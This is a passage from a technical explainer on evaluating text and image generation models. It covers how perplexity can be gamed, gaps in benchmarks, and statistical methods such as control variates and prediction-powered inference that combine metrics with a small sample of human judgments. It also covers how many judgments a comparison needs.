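A model can lower its perplexity by writing more plausible or less varied text, and the score doesn't show which.

Franca and Tong's program prints the 400 most common word fragments in order, over and over, so it produces the same text every time. It had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, one of the best trained models. Researchers often guard against repetition by also reporting how varied the word fragments are within each text. That check also failed, because the program uses 400 different fragments equally often and so scored 5.93, compared with 5.48 for real text.

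Nobody is likely to release a program like that, but ordinary tuning can cause a milder form of the same problem. Diffusion language models can write a text in more or fewer steps. For two of the models in the study, taking more steps improved perplexity, but the texts moved further from real writing on a measure that compares whole collections of texts. One model's texts became more alike, and the other's became more repetitive. Choosing the number of steps by perplexity would have made both models worse in these respects.

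Franca and Tong recommend combining judgments of individual texts with measures of variety and comparisons with real text. They also suggest checking that any new metric ranks the nonsense programs last.

Some developers of image models now take similar precautions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains image models to improve on their own output, reports scores from both the official judge and a second vision model that answers the same questions. The second model also checks every test image for visual styles that nobody requested. If only the official judge's scores rose, the image model would probably have learned that judge's quirks. But the second judge can't expose a mistake that both judges make.

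### Errors that nobody listed

Tests with known errors cover only the errors that someone thought to include. T2IScoreScore covers missing objects, wrong attributes, wrong actions and wrong arrangements. A metric could get a perfect score on it without detecting a sixth finger, because the prompts rarely specify how many fingers people have. Leiter and colleagues deliberately kept distorted images if the property they were testing was right, so a calculator with its buttons in the wrong order could still count as correct.

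New models also make new kinds of images, which older tests may not cover. A test written in 2023 might not have included a dining table without chairs. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) addresses part of this problem by continually generating new prompts, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to a fixed set. But its scores still depend on an automatic evaluator, and the paper describes human evaluation as an important complement.

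People therefore still have to look at the outputs, even though their ratings can mix up beauty and faithfulness. Researchers can reduce that problem by asking about each quality separately. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators whether an image matched its prompt and, in a separate question, whether the objects were well formed. They didn't need the second answer for their analysis, but asked for it so that annotators could object to a misshapen dog without marking the image as unfaithful.

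## How can metrics and a few human judgments be used together?

Researchers can run a metric on every output and have people judge a random sample. The human judgments remove the metric's bias, and the metric makes the human average more precise, so researchers need fewer judgments. In two studies covering summaries, question answering and translation, the number of judgments needed fell by less than a fifth on average.

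### Correcting a biased metric

If researchers replace human judgments with a metric that correlates with them, the metric's systematic errors remain in the results. One question in the data of Chaganty and colleagues was when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. Two systems answered "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, but ROUGE-L gave the answer a perfect score because the reference answer contained the same mistake. Scoring more outputs only makes the estimate of the metric's average more precise, and that average may be far from the average human judgment.

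Suppose a metric marks 60% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers as correct. People check 200 random answers and find 75% correct, while the metric marks 62% of the same 200 as correct. The metric is 13 points too low on the sample, so we add 13 points to its overall figure and get 73%.

We can also start from the human figure of 75%. The metric's score was 2 points higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers. Subtracting those 2 points from 75% again gives 73%. Here the metric is used only to correct for the chance selection of answers that people judged.

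Subtracting the full 2 points makes sense only if the metric tracks people's judgments closely. If the two are unrelated, the correction adds noise. Chaganty and colleagues therefore scale the correction by how well the metric predicts the judgments. They use control variates, a standard statistical technique for making an estimate less noisy.

### Deriving the estimator

Suppose people judge n random outputs, with one judgment each. Let V be the real variance between outputs, meaning the variance of the average judgment that each output would get from many people. Let A be the annotator variance. The plain average of the n judgments then has a variance of

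(V + A) / n

Now rescale the metric so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the outputs. If y is the judgment of an output and m is its rescaled metric score, the new estimate is the average over the sample of

y − a × m

Because m averages zero over all the outputs, subtracting a × m doesn't change the estimate on average, whatever the value of a, so even a badly biased metric can't bias the result.

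The best a is the one that gives the least noise. Let r be the metric's correlation with the average human judgment. The covariance between y and m is then r√V, and the variance of y − a × m is

V + A − 2a × r√V + a²

This is smallest when a = r√V, which gives V(1 − r²) + A. The metric has removed a share r² of the variance between outputs but none of the annotator variance. Dividing the old variance by the new one, and writing g for A / V, gives

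(1 + g) / (1 − r² + g)

A ratio of 1.14 means that 100 judgments combined with the metric are as precise as 114 judgments alone.

### How much it saves

The table applies the formula to the values of g that Chaganty and colleagues measured for different judging tasks. The last row comes from their experiment in which workers corrected summaries.

| What people did | g | Ratio if r = 0.5 | Ratio with a perfect metric |
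|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fluency | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| Rated overall quality | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Judged whether an answer was correct | 0.95 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| Rated redundancy | 0.61 | 1.18 | 2.6 |
| Edited the summary | 0.36 | 1.23 | 3.8 |

Even a perfect metric only halves the number of overall ratings needed, because people still have to set the level of the scores and their judgments are noisy. If people edit the outputs instead of rating them, a metric would need a correlation of 0.82 to halve the work.

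Chaganty and colleagues needed about 7% to 13% fewer human judgments when they also used metrics such as ROUGE and a measure of sentence similarity. They estimate that the same metrics would have saved about 30% to 41% if the human judgments had contained no noise. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other unbiased method using the same judgments and metric scores has a lower worst-case variance.

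Researchers could lower g by averaging several ratings per output, but this would be a poor use of money. If g is 1, r is 0.5 and the budget covers 300 ratings, three ratings for each of 100 outputs give an estimate with nearly twice the variance of one rating for each of 300. The estimate gets worse because it covers fewer outputs, even though the ratio improves.

The method also needs metric scores for many outputs that people haven't judged. Without them, researchers can't tell whether the judged sample was unusually good or bad, and the metric doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed. Researchers must also estimate *a* from the data, which introduces a small bias that shrinks quickly as the number of judgments grows.

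### What "unbiased" means

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many random samples it averages out to the rating people would give if they judged every output, though that rating may be wrong.

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive replies, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. Suppose someone used the workers' answers to correct the results of a perfect automatic fact-checker. The correction would remove the gap between the fact-checker's much higher figure and the workers' 2.2%, as if that gap were the fact-checker's bias. The final estimate would be close to 2.2%, and more judgments from the same workers would make it more precise but not more accurate.

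Asking people for edits instead of ratings reduces noise, but Chaganty and colleagues point out that changing the question also changes what the estimate measures.

### Prediction-powered evaluation

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a general way to combine a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. Besides an estimate, it gives confidence intervals and significance tests. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use it to compare two translation systems. They estimate the difference in quality as

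human difference on judged sentences + λ × (metric difference on the other sentences − metric difference on judged sentences)

The multiplier λ plays the same role as a above. If it is zero, the formula gives the ordinary human result.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations from the 2022 to 2024 WMT contests, in which people had scored every sentence. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 sentences with their human scores and 800 more with the human scores hidden, and checked whether each 95% confidence interval contained the true difference over the whole set. Only about 30% of the intervals did when they used GEMBA, a language-model judge, alone. Combining GEMBA with the human scores brought the share close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human scores alone.

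Very small samples are still risky. In simulations with two equally good systems and 20 judged sentences, the standard version of the test wrongly found one system better in 7% to 12% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, because it underestimates uncertainty when there are so few judgments. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the differences to estimate how large a result chance can produce, made this error in close to 5% of trials.

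Researchers should also give both systems the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### Ranking metrics by the judgments they save

Gao and colleagues also propose ranking metrics by the share of human judgments each one saves. For each pair of systems, they correlate the sentence-by-sentence differences in human score with the differences in metric score. They then square the correlation and average it over all pairs. A result of 0.15 means a study needs about 15% fewer human judgments for the same precision, as long as the metric also scores many unjudged sentences.

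This agrees with the earlier formula. If the ratio is (1 + g) / (1 − r² + g), the share of judgments saved is r² / (1 + g), which is the squared correlation between the metric and one person's judgment. With r = 0.5 and g = 1, the share saved is 12.5%.

The resulting ranking can differ greatly from one based on system-level correlation. The table shows five of the 35 metrics that Gao and colleagues compared on Japanese–English translations from 2023, with ranks in brackets.

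| Metric | System-level Pearson correlation | Human judgments saved |
|---|---|---|
| XLsim | 0.987 (1) | 5.6% (19) |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.987 (2) | 10.1% (1) |
| COMET | 0.967 (13) | 9.6% (2) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.959 (21) | 9.3% (3) |
| Random-sysname, a random baseline | 0.288 (34) | 0.1% (35) |

XLsim and CometKiwi-XXL rank systems by average score about equally well, but CometKiwi-XXL saves nearly twice as many human judgments. To save judgments, a metric has to predict, for each sentence, which of two translations people will score higher and by how much. Ranking metrics by the judgments they save therefore gives an order closer to rankings based on individual sentences.

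It also separates more pairs of metrics. On the same data, Gao and colleagues found significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs with it, compared with 389 with system-level Pearson correlation. Across all six datasets, the predicted savings had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the number of judgments that each metric saved in repeated sampling.

But the savings in these tests were small, between 9% and 19% for the best metric on each dataset. Modern translation metrics are much better than ROUGE, but predicting the difference between two translations of the same sentence is harder than predicting either translation's score. The metrics' average correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 with the separate scores and 0.17 to 0.25 with the differences.

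A metric that greatly reduces the number of human judgments needed may still be unreliable without any. The saving depends on the square of the correlation, which ignores its sign, so a metric that consistently preferred the worse translation could save as much work as one that preferred the better. Someone with no budget for human judgments needs a metric that ranks systems correctly, and pairwise accuracy measures this more directly.

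### Saving more by assuming more

Researchers can save more if they model how metrics make mistakes. An earlier example, *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023), compared popular metrics with human evaluations of chatbots, summaries and translations. Used alone, the metrics agreed with the human evaluations on only about half of the pairs of systems. The most common disagreement was a metric rating one system as better when the human evaluations showed no significant difference.

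Deriu and colleagues use a sample of human judgments to estimate how often the metric makes each kind of mistake, then work backwards from its verdicts. Suppose, ignoring ties, that the metric picks system A on 80% of the inputs where people prefer A and on 30% of those where people prefer B. If it picks A half the time overall, people's true preference for A, p, must satisfy

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5

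so p is 40%. The metric alone suggested a tie, but people prefer B. The full method also handles ties and takes account of the uncertainty in the error rates.

The method needed about half the usual number of human judgments and gave the same result as a fully human evaluation in 95% of cases. Some of this saving may come from collecting judgments in batches and stopping once a pair has a clear winner, which would also reduce the work in a study without a metric. The method also assumes that the metric makes mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard inputs, which is doubtful.

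Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, take on the harder task of estimating how well each model does on each prompt. Collecting enough human judgments for every prompt would be very expensive, so they use a method called tensor factorisation to share information between prompts. They describe each model by ten hidden skills, each prompt by how much it demands of each skill, and each rater by how much weight each skill gets in that rater's scores. A model's strength on a prompt is then the sum over the ten skills of

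model's skill × prompt's demand × rater's weight

Suppose there are only two skills, lettering and counting. An image model's skills are 0.9 and 0.2, the prompt's demands for them are 1 and 0.5, and the weights people give them are 1 and 2. The model's strength on this prompt is the sum of skill × demand × weight, which is 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. A second formula converts strengths into the probability of each rating or preference.

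The researchers first estimate the skills and demands from automatic judges alone. They then keep those numbers fixed and use the human judgments only to estimate people's ten weights and the cut-offs between ratings. This takes far fewer human judgments than studying every prompt separately. On BigGen Bench, a test of language models, they used 10% of the human ratings, or about 278 ratings for 695 prompts.

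The method predicted unseen human judgments better than methods that used human judgments alone. With 10% of the human comparisons in the Gecko image benchmark, it could not distinguish the image models Imagen and SDXL on prompts that combine several elements, but it found Imagen significantly worse on a category involving counting, a difference that an overall score would not show.

The method can miss qualities that people notice but none of the automatic judges detect. If every judge fails to detect extra fingers, the hidden skills won't include drawing hands, and no choice of human weights can add it. In simulations, the method handled judges with a shared bias as long as the judges were varied, but it did worse when they were near-copies and their ratings differed from people's. Control variates don't have this weakness, because a useless metric saves no work but does no other harm.

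The confidence intervals also treat the first stage as exact, so they can be too narrow. Maia Polo and colleagues provide a slower method that includes the first stage's uncertainty. That uncertainty matters for findings such as their estimate that Llama 3.3 70B is significantly better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of a set of Arena prompts. Nobody had compared the two models on most of those prompts, so the estimate depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

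### How many judgments a comparison needs

Before looking for savings, researchers need to know how many judgments a study requires. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for pairwise comparisons. Let d be the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%, leaving out ties. With n judgments, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5 / √n. For a 90% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 3.24 standard errors, so

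n ≈ 2.63 / d²

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of judgments needed. These counts exclude ties, so more judgments have to be collected in practice. If ties and "both are bad" votes were as common as in the early Arena log, getting 731 usable votes would take about 1,140 votes in total.

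A study that finds no significant difference between two models often has too few judgments to detect one. If a new model's true win rate is 56%, a study with 100 judgments has only about a 22% chance of detecting the improvement. Reporting the confidence interval shows this uncertainty. A model that wins 52 of 100 comparisons has an interval from about 42% to 62%, so it could be clearly worse than its rival or clearly better.

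Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes each. The median pair had a win rate of about 82% and needed only 26 votes. Six pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and these typically needed about 500 votes. These data don't support Lee's conclusion that most comparisons involve small differences that need more judgments than researchers usually collect. Small differences are probably more common when a developer compares two versions of the same model.

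Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 judgments and using its win rate to plan the full study, but the win rate from such a small pilot is unreliable. If a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study might need anything from a few dozen judgments to many thousands. It is safer to decide what size of improvement would matter and collect enough judgments to detect it.

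Choosing prompts carefully helps only in some cases. Lee proves that if all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing the judgments between them does much better than following their natural proportions. If a few kinds account for most of the difference, a short first round of judgments can find them, and the remaining judgments can go to those kinds.

Lee also recommends curated prompts, because results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Arena. But the typical win rate was no further from 50% on MT-Bench than on Arena, and three of MT-Bench's 15 model pairs were so close that the typical one needed nearly 1,900 judgments. A model may also win on curated prompts and lose on the ones its users write.

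A metric that saves 15% of the judgments reduces these numbers only slightly. A study of a model with a 56% win rate then needs about 620 judgments instead of 731. With all 731, the study could detect a win rate of 55.5%.
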